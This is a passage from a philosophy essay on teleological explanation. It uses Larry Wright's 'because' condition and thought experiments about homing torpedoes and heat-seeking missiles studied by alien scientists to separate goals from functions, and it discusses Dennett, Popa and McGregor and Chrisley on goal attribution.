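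Much of Wright's analysis depends on the word "because", which he explained as "is brought about by the fact that". This rules out some ordinary uses. "The ship must be to port, because the torpedo has turned to port" gives a reason for believing that the ship is to port, but the turn did not put the ship there. The Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, whom Noble quotes in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, warned that being a cause, serving to explain and being responsible for something are not the same. Wright chose the most demanding of these, requiring that the tendency help bring the behaviour about.

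A tendency can help explain behaviour without any influence from the future, since it can exist before anything comes of it. A council may close a footbridge on a calm day because the bridge tends to sway in high winds. The closure is due to a fact about the bridge that was already true, even if the bridge stays closed and nobody ever sways on it again. Similarly, turning towards noise already tends to produce hits when the torpedo leaves its tube, and this remains true if the torpedo runs out of fuel and sinks. Wright's condition therefore mentions only the tendency, not the hit. Koons goes further and argues that a fact about what tends to lead to what is a timeless fact about how the world works, rather than a fact about the present case. He thinks such facts can be part of causal explanations of what happens now.

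The footbridge is a slightly too easy example because the councillors act on their knowledge that it sways, whereas nobody in the torpedo knows what turning tends to do. Wright's formula does not specify how a tendency influences behaviour without such knowledge, and philosophers have disagreed since 1976 about whether the answer lies in the system's past or in how it works at present.

The formula may also apply to things that have no goals. Koons describes a channel in which water flows too fast for silt to settle. The fast flow keeps the channel clear, and the water flows fast because its flow keeps the channel clear, since silt would otherwise slow it down. Both of Wright's conditions appear to hold, yet hardly anyone would say that the water flows fast in order to keep the channel clear. Koons gives this as a problem about functions, but flowing is something that water does, so it seems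 to be a problem about behaviour as well.

Andrew Woodfield wanted to exclude such cases by adding a third condition, that the result must contribute to the thing's well-being. This excludes the water, which has no well-being, but it also excludes the torpedo, which has none either and is destroyed by a hit. Woodfield's condition may be right for animals and plants, but anyone who wants to include the torpedo and exclude the water will need a different solution, probably a stricter account of "because".

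### A turn to port and a jammed rudder

Two torpedoes of the same model are running north, with a ship some way off to port. The first works properly and curves round to hit the ship. In the second, the rod connecting the motor to the rudder has just snapped, and the rudder has jammed to port. By luck, the ship lies on the resulting curve, so this torpedo hits it too. Seen from above, the two turns look alike.

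We would say that the first torpedo turned in order to hit the ship, while the second just happened to turn the right way. Someone who looked only at these two tracks would have no grounds for the distinction, which is a problem for theories that identify goals by the outcomes of behaviour.

Both turns arguably meet the tendency condition, since with the ship where it is, turning to port leads to a hit. One could object that *turning to port with a jammed rudder* has no such tendency, because a torpedo in that state usually circles until its fuel runs out. That is also true, which is awkward for the condition, because every turn belongs to many types and whether it "tends" to produce a hit can depend on which type we choose. If we describe the turn narrowly, the condition already excludes the second torpedo. But it would be unwise to rely on this, since we would be choosing the description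 to get the answer we wanted.

The because condition gives the same answer under either description. The second torpedo's rudder is over to port because a rod snapped. The fact that turning to port tends to lead to hits does not explain why the rod snapped, since it would have snapped just the same with the ship to starboard or with no ship at all. In the first torpedo, a mechanism that steers towards ships moved the rudder, and the torpedo has that mechanism because turning towards ships tends to lead to hits.

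An engineer could easily tell the working torpedo from the jammed one by running twenty trials in a test tank, ten with a recording of ship's noise to port and ten with it to starboard. The working torpedo would turn towards the noise in all twenty trials, while the jammed one would always turn to port, and so towards the noise in only ten. Repeated trials can therefore provide evidence about whether a torpedo turned for the sake of a hit, even though a single turn may provide none.

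The trials show that noise controls the working rudder, but they do not establish the because condition's further claim that the rudder moves because such movements tend to produce hits. To support that claim we would need other evidence, for example that the designers first tried the microphones the other way round, found that the torpedoes steered away from their targets, and changed the wiring. We could look this up in the designers' notebooks without any special insight into purposes. The example therefore supports Wright's argument in "Explanation and Teleology" that teleological explanations are orthodox by an empiricist's standards and call for no new method.

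### Goals alongside mechanisms

Suppose an engineer can explain every stage of the first torpedo's turn, from the microphones to the rudder. Someone could object that the goal then had nothing to do with the turn. The sound, the voltage and the motor were together sufficient for it, so it would have happened whatever it tended to bring about.

On this view, once we know the mechanism, the statement about the goal is false, or at least explains nothing. In the 1960s and 1970s, the argument was mostly about brains. Neurophysiologists hoped to explain all behaviour by events in the nervous system, and many people thought that success would leave no room for purposes.

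In *Mechanisms and Purposive Behavior III* (1974), Wright considered several versions of four arguments that neurophysiology is incompatible with a dispositional view of purposiveness, and rejected them all as unsound. On a dispositional view, to have a purpose is to be disposed to behave in certain ways under certain circumstances, much as a brittle glass is disposed to break when dropped. He also sketched a mechanistic position that he thought plainly compatible with this view. The glass example suggests why one might expect them to be compatible. A physicist who explains why the glass broke by describing the bonds between its molecules hasn't shown that it wasn't brittle, but has, if anything, explained what its brittleness consists in.

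The argument from sufficiency also has a weak point, because it takes the torpedo's wiring for granted. With that wiring, a louder sound to port is enough to move the rudder to port. But if turning towards ships had not tended to bring about hits, the engineers would have wired the torpedo differently, and the same sound would have moved the rudder some other way. So it is not true that the turn would have happened whatever it tended to bring about. The tendency makes a difference through the mechanism, at least if we may count the engineers' work.

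Wright differs most from Charles Taylor on whether the depth of an explanation matters. Taylor's question was about the most basic level of explanation, so evidence of mechanisms at that level counted against goals. Wright's two conditions apply regardless of level, so a torpedo can meet both and still be entirely mechanical. This makes his analysis much more useful than Taylor's for artefacts. It also means that a complete theory of the brain would not by itself show that people have no goals.

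Wilkes gave another reason why explanations with and without intentions need not conflict. Noble quotes her as finding it increasingly difficult to think of any real case in which the two compete to explain exactly the same thing. Usually people are puzzled by different things. Someone repairing a torpedo may want to know why the motor started when it did, which the circuit explains, while someone on the ship may want to know why the torpedo keeps following them, which its goal explains.

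This is partly right, but Wright needs more. In his formula, the goal explains why B occurs, rather than answering some other question about the torpedo, and B is the same turn that the circuit explains. He is therefore committed to two true causal explanations of one turn. That seems unobjectionable here, since they pick out different parts of the turn's causal background. In the same way, we often explain a fire by a dropped match and also by the dry summer.

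Defenders of teleology had usually wanted it to be a distinct form of explanation, and some thought Wright had conceded too much. *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation* counts Wright's analysis, with Nagel's, among the attempts that save teleology only by turning it into a kind of efficient causality. An efficient cause, in Aristotle's scheme, is whatever produces a thing or sets it moving, as a carpenter produces a table. The description is accurate, but it is a criticism only if one wanted teleological explanation to be distinct. Wright wanted empiricists to be able to accept teleological explanations, and they already accepted efficient causes.

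### From people to torpedoes

Wright thought that we learn to say "in order to" from cases of human action rather than from machines, such as a person driving to the post office to mail a letter. Driving there tends to get letters mailed, and the person drives there because it does. It is easy to see how the tendency brings about the behaviour in this case, since the person knows that post offices accept letters, wants to mail one, and acts accordingly.

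Wright thought that when we say a torpedo does something "in order to" bring about a result, we extend the way we talk about people by a sort of metaphor. The extended use drops the reference to a conscious purpose but keeps the consequence-etiology. The word "memory" was similarly extended from people to computers, yet a technician who reports that a computer has run out of memory is stating a plain fact. On this view, "in order to" can be literally true of a torpedo even though the phrase was first applied to people.

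That would answer Richard Taylor's suspicion about tacit human purposes. Wright could agree that the words first applied to human purposes and still deny that we have to mention a human purpose to say what makes the statement about the torpedo true. His answer works only if human action has a consequence-etiology, and if that etiology is what carries over when we extend the words beyond human action. Nissen later disputed both claims.

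Other critics considered how well the analysis served empiricists. In *Wright and Taylor*, Minton (1975) treated Wright's and Charles Taylor's accounts together as "empiricist teleology". He also cited Clark Hull, a leading behaviourist, and Niko Tinbergen, who studied instinct in animals. Hull's psychology was meant to do without goals, so it is a hard test for anyone who claims that goals are scientifically respectable.

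As Ayers explains, in theories of Hull's type, a psychologist who wants to speak of "hunger" has to tie the word to two things that anyone can measure, the number of hours since the animal last ate and how it responds to food. With enough such terms, a psychologist might predict that a rat will run to the food box without ever adding that it runs there *in order to eat*. An empiricist who wants to add this has to explain what it tells us that we could check. Wright's answer is that saying the rat runs in order to eat means that it runs because running tends to lead to food. If that is right, we would normally expect the running to die out once the box has been empty for long enough.

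But a behaviourist could happily accept that answer. B. F. Skinner had studied what he called operant behaviour, which becomes more frequent when a certain result depends on it. A rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. Skinner claimed that this was "essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* (1976), Jon Ringen argued that Charles Taylor's own analysis of goals gives this claim some support, though fairly limited. If so, Taylor was wrong to think that all behaviourist research shared a mechanistic outlook, and the behaviourists he had attacked in 1964 for leaving out purpose were partly studying it.

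The lever-pressing rat also fits Wright's conditions, since pressing the lever tends to bring food and the rat presses it because pressing tends to bring food. In *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985), Ringen defended this result against Douglas Porpora, who had objected that Wright's analysis was ambiguous. Ringen thought the ambiguity helped Wright, because it let him accommodate counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. But Ringen also noticed that the way common sense deals with some of these cases suggests a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires. A rat may well have beliefs and desires, but if the connection is as close as Ringen suspected, we cannot just drop the reference to a mind when we speak of torpedoes.

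## Alien scientists and a guided missile: a machine's goal and its maker's purpose

People built the homing torpedo to sink ships, so its makers gave it a purpose, whether or not its turns have a goal. In "Functions" (1973), Wright argued that the goal of a machine's behaviour is distinct from the purpose of the machine. If he was right, someone who knew nothing about a machine's makers might still discover its goal.

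### Goals of behaviour and functions of things

Wright took "goal-directed" to describe behaviour. People call a torpedo goal-directed, but he thought this was an indirect way of talking about how it behaves once it is running. Functions belong mostly to things, although some behaviour has a function but no goal. Blinking, for example, keeps the eye moist, but people do not usually blink in order to moisten their eyes.

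He proposed that a thing X has the function Z when two conditions hold:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) X's presence results in Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of the heart's being there, so pumping is the heart's function. The heart also makes a sound that is useful to doctors, but nobody has a heart because of the sound. Clause (b) rules out cases like the oxygen in our blood. Oxygen is there because it combines readily with haemoglobin, so clause (a) alone would make combining with haemoglobin its function. But the combining is how the oxygen comes to be carried in the blood, not a consequence of its being there.

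Wright meant the formula to cover both organs and artefacts. With an artefact, the "because" involves someone's choice. A watch has a second hand because a watchmaker expected it to show the seconds. Faulty artefacts are a problem for the formula. A windscreen-washer switch that leaves the factory broken still has the function of working the washer, but it cannot be there because it works the washer. Wright allowed that with designed things it can be enough that someone put X there to do Z.

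In *Functions*, a later work than Wright's, Godfrey-Smith says that much of Wright's analysis comes from his attention to the difference between a function and a lucky benefit. On Wright's view, a part's contribution to a goal of the system that contains it is a function only if it explains why the part is there. He therefore rejected theories that count any contribution to a goal as a function.

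In Wright's plankton example, light and oxygen normally change together, so someone who only watched a lake could not tell which of them the plankton were keeping constant. In a tank, an experimenter can dim a lamp while keeping the oxygen the same, then change the oxygen while leaving the lamp alone. If the plankton respond to the change in light but not to the change in oxygen, the goal of their movement is constant light.

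An experiment with a lamp could not show that the function of the plankton's movement was to keep their oxygen constant, as Wright thought. To support that claim, a biologist would need evidence about why plankton that moved this way did better than plankton that did not.

### An abandoned missile store

We can try to separate goal and function in the same way for a machine. Imagine that alien scientists land on a planet whose inhabitants have gone. They find a store of working heat-seeking missiles and an automatic launcher, but no manuals they can read. They understand physics and engineering, but they have never heard of aircraft or war. One of their flying probes passes overhead, the launcher fires, and a missile follows the probe around a hill and explodes next to it. The aliens have several hundred more missiles and plenty of probes, and they want to know what the missiles aim at.

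The alien scientists begin by moving the missile's target, a probe. On each of forty flights, they wait until the missile is in the air and then toss a coin to decide whether the probe will turn left or right. Tossing the coin after the launch rules out the explanation that the launcher set the missile's whole course in advance. The missile turns to the same side as the probe on thirty-nine flights, whereas a missile that did not respond to the probe would do so on about twenty.

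The aliens also wonder whether the probe pulls the missile towards it, as a magnet pulls a nail. They hang an unfuelled missile next to a hot probe, and the missile doesn't move. When they use a small explosive charge to knock a flying missile off course, it steers back. So the missile moves under its own power and corrects for at least some disturbances.

Next the scientists stretch a large sheet across the missile's path, leaving plenty of room on either side. The sheet lets heat radiation through, and the missile flies straight into it. The missile could still have been trying to reach the probe, since birds also fly into window panes on their way somewhere. It cannot detect the sheet, so the result shows only that its steering can handle a narrow range of obstacles, just as a thermostat can handle a narrow range of weather.

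Human infants expect more than this of a moving object. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes experiments in which nine-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the situation changed, the infants could work out what new action would take the small circle to the same place. An infant who thought of the missile this way would presumably expect it to go round the sheet.

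The paper argues that infants can do this without crediting the circle with a mind. It illustrates the point with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" attributes a goal to the chicken, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire. The aliens are looking for the first kind of answer.

In their third experiment, they fly a probe past the launcher with a burning flare as a decoy fifty metres to one side, and the missile heads for the flare on eighteen flights out of twenty. They then try a cold glider of the same shape as the probe and a lamp that is bright but cool, and the launcher doesn't respond to either. When they try a hot metal box under a balloon, it fires a missile at the box every time.

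The aliens then launch a missile at a flare that burns out before the missile reaches it, with nothing else hot in the sky. The missile flies on in roughly a straight line and explodes twenty seconds later. If the aliens light a second flare within those twenty seconds, the missile turns towards it. Finally, they take the explosive out of some missiles, and these steer exactly as the others did.

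| Experiment | What the missile does | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the probe after launch | Turns to the same side on 39 of 40 flights | The target's present position controls the steering | Which feature of the target matters |
| Put a sheet in the way | Flies into the sheet | The missile cannot avoid what it cannot detect | Whether it was trying to reach the probe |
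| Light a flare beside the probe | Goes to the flare on 18 of 20 flights | Heat guides the steering, not shape | Whether it aims at heat or mistakes the flare for something else |
| Let the only flare burn out | Flies on and explodes after 20 seconds | Steering requires heat now, exploding does not | What the last 20 seconds of flight were aimed at |
| Remove the explosive | Steers as before | The steering does not depend on an explosion | What the explosive was for |

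### Aircraft, heat or explosion

The aliens might consider whether the missile's goal is to hit aircraft (or whatever they call things like their probes), to reach the hottest object in view, or to explode.

Exploding is probably not the goal of the steering. A missile that turned in order to explode could have dived into the ground, which was closer than the probe, or exploded on the launcher. Missiles with no explosive in them also turn the same way. But exploding is itself a piece of behaviour, and a missile usually explodes when it comes within a few metres of something hot. Wright's formula applies to one piece of behaviour at a time, so the turn and the explosion could have different goals.

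Choosing between aircraft and heat is much harder. In the decoy experiment the missile left the probe for the flare, which suggests that its goal was heat, but it may have been aiming at an aircraft and made a mistake. A hawk that dives on a wooden pigeon is still hunting pigeons, and someone who runs after a stranger, thinking it is a friend, is still trying to catch up with the friend.

If the missile goes for the flare by mistake, we would like some further sign of the mistake. The hawk lets go of the wooden pigeon, and the person apologises to the stranger. A missile that explodes can't do anything similar, but the aliens could remove the explosive, catch the missile in a net and launch it at the same flare repeatedly. It goes for the flare the tenth time just as it did the first. Nothing in its behaviour corresponds to finding out that the flare was the wrong thing, which is some reason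 to say that it was after heat.

But suppose the aliens find a newer model. It compares two wavelengths of heat radiation and ignores ordinary flares, because they burn hotter than an engine. It seems to be aiming at something more like an aircraft. The aliens then make a flare that emits the two wavelengths in the same proportions as an engine, and the new missile chases it. A third model might also check how fast the object is moving, but the aliens could put the flare on a fast glider.

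Each improvement reduces the number of things that can fool the missile, but none makes it respond only to aircraft. The aliens can learn from steering experiments which objects the missile treats alike, but not which of those objects are the right targets. They would need to know that to say the missile had made a mistake. Scheffler's difficulty with the cat and the bowl of cream was milder in one respect, because the cat could tell a mouse from cream.

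Opening the missile does not obviously help the aliens identify its goal. Its nose contains a detector, a circuit that turns the fins until the heat source stops drifting across the detector's view, and a timer. The aliens could now describe the goal even more narrowly, as keeping a spot of heat still on the detector, much as someone could say that a thermostat regulates the temperature of its own metal strip. The detector responds to flares and engines in the same way, so the aliens could not tell from the wiring that it represents one rather than the other. Researchers who study AI systems face similar choices between watching a system and looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that neither method can measure goal-directedness objectively.

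Wright's treatment of the plankton suggests an answer. The lamp in the tank is a decoy, since it separates light from the oxygen that normally goes with it. Wright says that the goal of the plankton following the lamp is constant light, not that they are aiming at oxygen and have mistaken the lamp for the sun. If we treat the flare the same way, the goal of the missile's turn is to reach the heat, and bringing down aircraft is at most its function.

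This result conflicts with the natural way of applying Wright's later formula. On that formula, a hit was the torpedo's goal because engineers had made torpedoes turn towards noise in order to score hits. By the same reasoning, if Wright correctly identified the function of the plankton's daily movement, that movement tends to keep their oxygen constant and occurs because it does. Constant oxygen should therefore be their goal as well. Yet in 1973 Wright had used the plankton to show that the function of a behaviour can differ from its goal.

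We could keep the distinction only if "because" worked differently for goals than for functions. Perhaps a goal has to explain how the behaviour adjusts from moment to moment, while a function explains why the animal or machine behaves that way at all. Light would then be the plankton's goal and oxygen their function. But the torpedo's goal would become the noise, and we would have to stop saying that it turned in order to hit the ship, or at least admit that this describes its function.

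### When every missile misses

Another difficulty arises if the aliens' own equipment is unusual. Suppose the missiles' makers flew aircraft whose hottest part was the tail, whereas an alien probe leaves a long plume of hot gas behind it. Each missile steers for the hottest part of the plume and bursts ten metres behind the probe. When the aliens vary the speed, height and weather, the missiles compensate and still burst in the same place. By Braithwaite's or Nagel's standards, the aliens would have excellent evidence that the missiles' goal was to burst ten metres behind a probe.

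Tugby discusses a version of this problem using Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims instead of killing them. In one version of the story, the victims cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. Tugby compares the shadows to what philosophers who write about dispositions call an antidote. Above a certain mass, a pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent it. The uranium itself has not changed and still has its disposition. In the same way, the bird may still have the goal of killing in surroundings where it never kills.

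Tugby also borrows the opposite case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which something produces an effect without having the matching disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that was not fragile, but made a sound when struck that annoyed a neighbour so much that he came and tore it apart. A simple test would classify the dish as fragile, because it would break if struck. Tugby suggests that Scheffler's cat, which is ready to go for cream, could be like the dish.

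An engineer who suspects boron can take out the rods. The aliens could similarly try a probe with a shorter plume, and the missiles would start to hit. But they could not tell from these experiments whether the hits or the bursts behind the target happened under normal conditions. If the explosive throws fragments only five metres, a burst at ten metres does no damage, and the aliens might infer that something has gone wrong, but that inference is already about what the explosive is for.

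### What the aliens can learn about functions

The story suggests that the aliens can find the missile's goal, but not its function, without its designer, though their experiments only narrow the goal down to a class of things that the missile treats alike. The experiments also leave Wright's "because" condition partly untested. An engineer could look up earlier designs in a notebook to learn why the torpedo turned towards noise. The aliens have no such records, and a missile that had come together by chance would pass all their tests.

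The aliens can have some idea what the missile is for, so the claim about functions is too strong if it denies this. They can see that the missile carries a powerful explosive in a casing that breaks into sharp fragments, and that the explosive goes off close to hot flying objects. Somebody worked hard to achieve that combination, and it is very unlikely that they did so to produce heat or music. Wright's formula for functions concerns the past, but people often have good evidence about the past from what survives of it.

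Still, examining the missile does not reveal some facts about function. Imagine that a bronze plate is bolted near the tail of each missile. When the aliens remove it, the missile wobbles and misses by hundreds of metres, and when they put it back, the missile flies straight. They conclude that the plate is a stabiliser. In fact, it is there to display the maker's name, and the factory bolted it near the tail because that was the easiest place to drill. Its weight happens to cancel a design fault that nobody noticed.

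On Wright's account, the function of the plate is to show the maker's name. Steadying the missile is a lucky benefit, however much the missile depends on it, because that isn't why the plate is there. You can't distinguish a function from a lucky benefit by removing a part and seeing what goes wrong, though this is the obvious way to investigate a strange machine.

Some philosophers would say that the aliens got the function right. In 1976 Christopher Boorse defended the view that a thing performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. On this view, a pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a useful function on that occasion, whatever its owner bought it for. If the plate steadies every missile on every flight, Boorse could say that steadying is one of its ordinary functions. The aliens could then identify functions once they knew the goal, though if they were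 unsure of the goal, they would be unsure of the functions too. Wright's theory requires them to know why the plate is there.

The purpose of the whole missile is also hard to determine. Suppose that two countries on the planet had the same model. One bought it to shoot down aircraft. The other built it under licence to train pilots in dropping flares, and counted a flight as a success if the missile hit a flare. If the aliens found one missile from each country, they could not tell the two apart by examining them, because the missiles are identical. Yet a missile that hits a flare has failed if it belonged to the first country, and has done what it was for if it belonged to the second.

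The example supports Wright's view that function does not follow from behaviour. It also shows why the aliens could not tell whether the missile aimed at aircraft or heat. They wanted to know which of the things it chased were mistakes, and the people who ordered these two missiles seem to set the standard for what counts as a mistake.

### Popa's view that the goal belongs to people

Someone could go further and argue that the standard always comes from people, so the aliens were wrong to look for a goal of the missile's own. Popa defends a similar view about AI systems in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that such systems can be autonomous in a demanding sense, in that they can pursue a goal under changing conditions and set themselves smaller goals on the way. But they do this to serve goals that people set through the design. A system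 may act *as if* it is following a goal, and that may be enough for a minimal sort of agency, but she thinks the goal belongs to the people involved in the system's research, design and approval.

Her main example is software that monitors its users' mental health. When a user's answers are ambiguous, the program may overestimate the risk of self-harm and suggest a helpline. In her view, the program's workings alone cannot explain this. It makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help and preferred a false alarm to a missed case.

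Popa thinks animals differ from machines in that we can attribute the goals of surviving and reproducing to an animal even if it can't represent them, because those goals come from biology and not from anyone's plan. She thinks even artificial life forms that reproduced would do so for the sake of their makers' project, perhaps because breeding them was cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

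Popa is interested in who is responsible when a machine does harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn may leave a "responsibility gap", because nobody fully controls what they do. In one of his cases, a toy robot that has learned to run around an apartment collides with a child and injures them. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we leave human goals out of the description. The robot's makers wanted it to entertain children, and they should have allowed for the further requirement that a toy must not hurt them. If a Mars rover falls into a hole that it has learned to drive towards, it has failed to explore the planet as its makers intended, and they would probably accept responsibility for the fall.

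On this view, the missile made a mistake with the flare if its makers wanted to shoot down aircraft, but not if they wanted to train pilots. The aliens can't find out which purpose the makers had, but Popa could reasonably say that this is no objection to the view, since facts can exist even if nobody is left who knows them.

A more awkward problem is that the goal's owner can change while the missile's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an enemy captures a missile and fires it at one of the makers' own aircraft. The makers didn't want that, so the goal presumably now belongs to the enemy. Popa allows for this by emphasising deployment and approval as well as design. But the missile turns for the same reasons as before, so knowing whose goal it is doesn't help explain why it turned left.

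The makers' disappearance raises a similar issue, because nobody on the abandoned planet has any goals for the missile to serve. Popa could compare the missile to a will, which lets a person's wishes take effect after death. The comparison works for some purposes, but an executor has to know what the dead person wanted, whereas the missile steers by the heat in front of it.

Popa's contrast with animals also needs more support. A goal can be one's own even if it came from someone else. Children take many of their goals from their parents, and we still say the goals are theirs. She would probably answer that a child's goals come from nature and upbringing together, while a machine's begin in programming and training. These origins do differ, but it isn't obvious why a goal that came from natural selection can belong to an animal while one that came from a designer cannot belong to a machine.

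Most of what Popa says about responsibility still holds if we take it to be about functions. To decide who is to blame for the injured child, we need to know what people built the robot for, what they checked and who approved it. To prevent another accident, an engineer also needs to know what the robot's movements are directed at, which may be something its makers never wanted. In Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that kills the wrong people, what the weapon was built for differs from what its movements are directed at, and knowing the second would be useful even to someone who agreed with Popa about the first.

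### Dennett and the value of prediction

Popa's words "as if" recall Daniel Dennett, who thought that acting as if one has goals is very nearly all there is to having them. Someone who takes what Dennett called the *intentional stance* explains a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. He counted anything we can reliably predict this way as an intentional system, whatever it is like inside. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's present state, while someone taking the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its designer intended.

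Without restriction, this view would give goals to everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there. Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance must predict better than the alternatives, and physics predicts the lectern at least as well. But this seems to make goals depend on the observer. A Martian with unlimited powers of calculation could predict people from physics too, so people would seem to have beliefs for us but not for the Martian.

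Dennett replied with a story about a telephone call. Mrs Gardner hears that her husband is coming home with his boss and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to follow every movement of the car, including its braking at a junction where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett concluded that the Martian has missed a pattern in what people do.

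The aliens' missile has a pattern of this kind. Someone who knows that it ends up close to the hottest thing in view can predict where a flight will end without calculating the airflow over its fins. But prediction does not help the aliens choose between the goals that had troubled them, because "It wants to reach heat" and "It wants to hit aircraft and believes that the hottest thing is an aircraft" lead to the same predictions on every flight.

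In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett accepted a similar point about thermostats. A simple thermostat could control the level in a tank or the speed of a vehicle if someone connected it differently, so little in the device itself ties it to the temperature of a room. If it had more senses and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations would fit. This agrees with the aliens' experience of the newer missiles and suggests that a machine's goal may be more or less definite. Popa objects that such views fail to distinguish the minimal agency of a machine from the agency of an adult human, who can pursue goals of their own.

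### The ultra-scientist

The alien scientists knew what a goal was when they landed. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physical objects but has no intuitions about minds or aims. They illustrate this with the Sally–Anne test, an experiment in child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, Anne moves it to another box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Young children often point to where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist "doesn't even fail" the test, because she doesn't know what it is to look for something.

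In their thought experiment, the ultra-scientist studies an unfamiliar blob on a floor. A rugged slope above the floor leads down to two chutes, ten centimetres apart. On each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top, and the ball comes out of one of the chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is directly under the correct chute by the end of those five seconds. She also knows the blob's top speed. A line divides the floor into two halves, and she wants to predict which half the blob will be in after three seconds.

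She can work backwards from where it will probably end up. At three seconds, it has two seconds left to reach the chute, so

distance still to go ≤ 2 seconds × top speed

Suppose the top speed is 2 centimetres per second and the line runs midway between the chutes, 5 centimetres from each. After three seconds the blob must be within 4 centimetres of the chute it will reach, so it must be at least 1 centimetre over the line on that side. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*. The ultra-scientist has used an expected later event to predict an earlier one, but the later event does not cause the earlier one. She has only reasoned from a regularity she found in past trials.

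In principle she could avoid mentioning the end of the trial by listing all the releases after which the blob goes left, since the way the ball is released determines which chute it comes out of. But the slope is so rugged that the list would have no visible pattern, and "the blob ends up under the ball" is far shorter. If the ball went left whenever the machine released it to the left, she would not need to reason from the outcome.

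So far the blob could be following a force that draws it to the ball, and the ultra-scientist has something like the concept of a goal but nothing like that of a belief. If someone explained the Sally–Anne test to her in physical terms, she would now give the young children's answer. She would expect Sally to end up with the marble in her hand, so she would predict that Sally will go to the box that holds the marble.

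In a second experiment, the slope is inside a lead-lined box that hangs from cables in a vacuum chamber. After the box has closed, the ultra-scientist switches on a magnetic field that sends the ball to the other chute. No effect of this change can reach the blob, so she predicts that, contrary to her own rule, it will go to the chute where the ball *would* have come out, and it does. Her new principle is that the blob behaves in ways that would bring about the usual outcome if the world were as it usually is when the blob receives those influences. If we call the outcome a "goal" and the usual state of the world a "belief", this closely resembles how we ordinarily explain what people do.

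The aliens could run a version of this with a cloud bank. The cloud hides the probe from the missile for three seconds, the probe turns while hidden, and the missile flies on towards where the probe would have been without the turn. It acts as if it believed the probe had held its course.

But this method depends heavily on the word "usually", as the flare shows. On McGregor and Chrisley's account, the missile's belief corresponds to the most typical situation that fits what it has sensed. During the makers' wars, strong heat in the sky typically came from an aircraft, so a missile that chased a flare acted as if it believed the flare was an aircraft. But if the aliens used flares on eighty of their test flights and probes on twenty, the typical source of heat would be a flare, and a missile that chased a probe would be acting as if it believed the probe was a flare. To rule out this interpretation,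 the aliens would have to know where people used the missiles before the aliens arrived.

The account also counts some very simple systems as goal-directed. McGregor and Chrisley give two conditions that together justify explaining a system's behaviour by an outcome. The system must tend to cause the outcome, and working from the outcome must be the most practical way to predict what the system does in the meantime. A marble meets both conditions when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl with so many bumps that nobody can calculate its path. If someone opens a hole at the bottom while the marble is on its way, the marble carries on as it would have without the hole. By the same reasoning as before, it acts as if it believed that the bowl was intact.

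They might not mind, since they deliberately take no position on whether reasoning this way implies anything about goals or beliefs in the system itself. Their argument is about when it makes sense to reason from outcomes. Their first condition is close to Wright's tendency condition, but he also required that the behaviour occur because of its tendency. In place of that, they have a requirement about what is practical for someone making a prediction. A better computer could make the marble's path easy to calculate, and reasoning from the outcome would then no longer be the best way to predict it, even though the marble would still roll for the same reason.

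## What "because" has to mean, 1976 to the present

Wright's because condition concerns why behaviour occurs, so whether behaviour meets it should not depend on how clever the observer is. But "B occurs because it tends to bring about G" can mean two things.

Suppose again that the torpedo turns to port and hits a ship. One reason for the turn is that engineers tried several circuits and kept the one that steered towards noise, because torpedoes with that circuit hit ships. On the *history reading*, the because condition is true when somebody designed the system to behave as it does for the sake of the result, or when selection or learning favoured the behaviour because of its results. Another reason for the turn is that the ship lay to port. If it had been to starboard, a turn to starboard would have led to a hit, and the torpedo would have turned that way. On the *present-sensitivity reading*,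 the because condition is true when the system would now behave differently if different behaviour led to G.

The working torpedo meets the condition on both readings, so it gives us no reason to choose between them. Wright's wording doesn't settle the matter either. As Koons reports, the philosopher Ruth Millikan wanted to rewrite the condition to say that this instance of B occurs because *past instances* of B tended to bring about G. Wright rejected the change. Millikan complained that he had not explained how a truth about the present case could cause anything in the present. Koons answered her with his view that tendencies are timeless facts.

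The two versions give different answers when circumstances change. Suppose navies learn to make all their ships silent. The last homing torpedoes still turn towards any noise they hear because such turns used to produce hits, which is enough for Millikan's version. But turning towards noise no longer tends to produce hits, so the torpedoes fail Wright's conditions. Koons points out a similar result about functions, which he finds hard to believe. On Millikan's theory, the sightless eyes of cave fish still have the function of seeing.

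### A missile made by lightning and a missile with welded fins

Imagine that lightning strikes a scrapyard and, by coincidence, fuses the metal, wire and fuel into a working heat-seeking missile, identical to the ones the alien scientists tested. It takes off and follows an aircraft around a hill. If the aircraft had gone left, the missile would have gone left too, so it meets the "because" condition on the present-sensitivity reading. It fails the condition on the history reading, because nobody designed it and neither selection nor learning shaped its behaviour.

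Now imagine that engineers want to destroy a radio mast. They calculate that a missile with its fins at three degrees will follow a curve that ends at the mast, and they weld the fins at that angle. The missile flies along this curve because the curve leads to the mast, at least on the history reading. But if the enemy had moved the mast a hundred metres the night before, the missile would have flown the same way and missed. It fails on the present-sensitivity reading. (The torpedo with the jammed rudder fails on both, since a snapped rod fixed its course and nobody chose it.)

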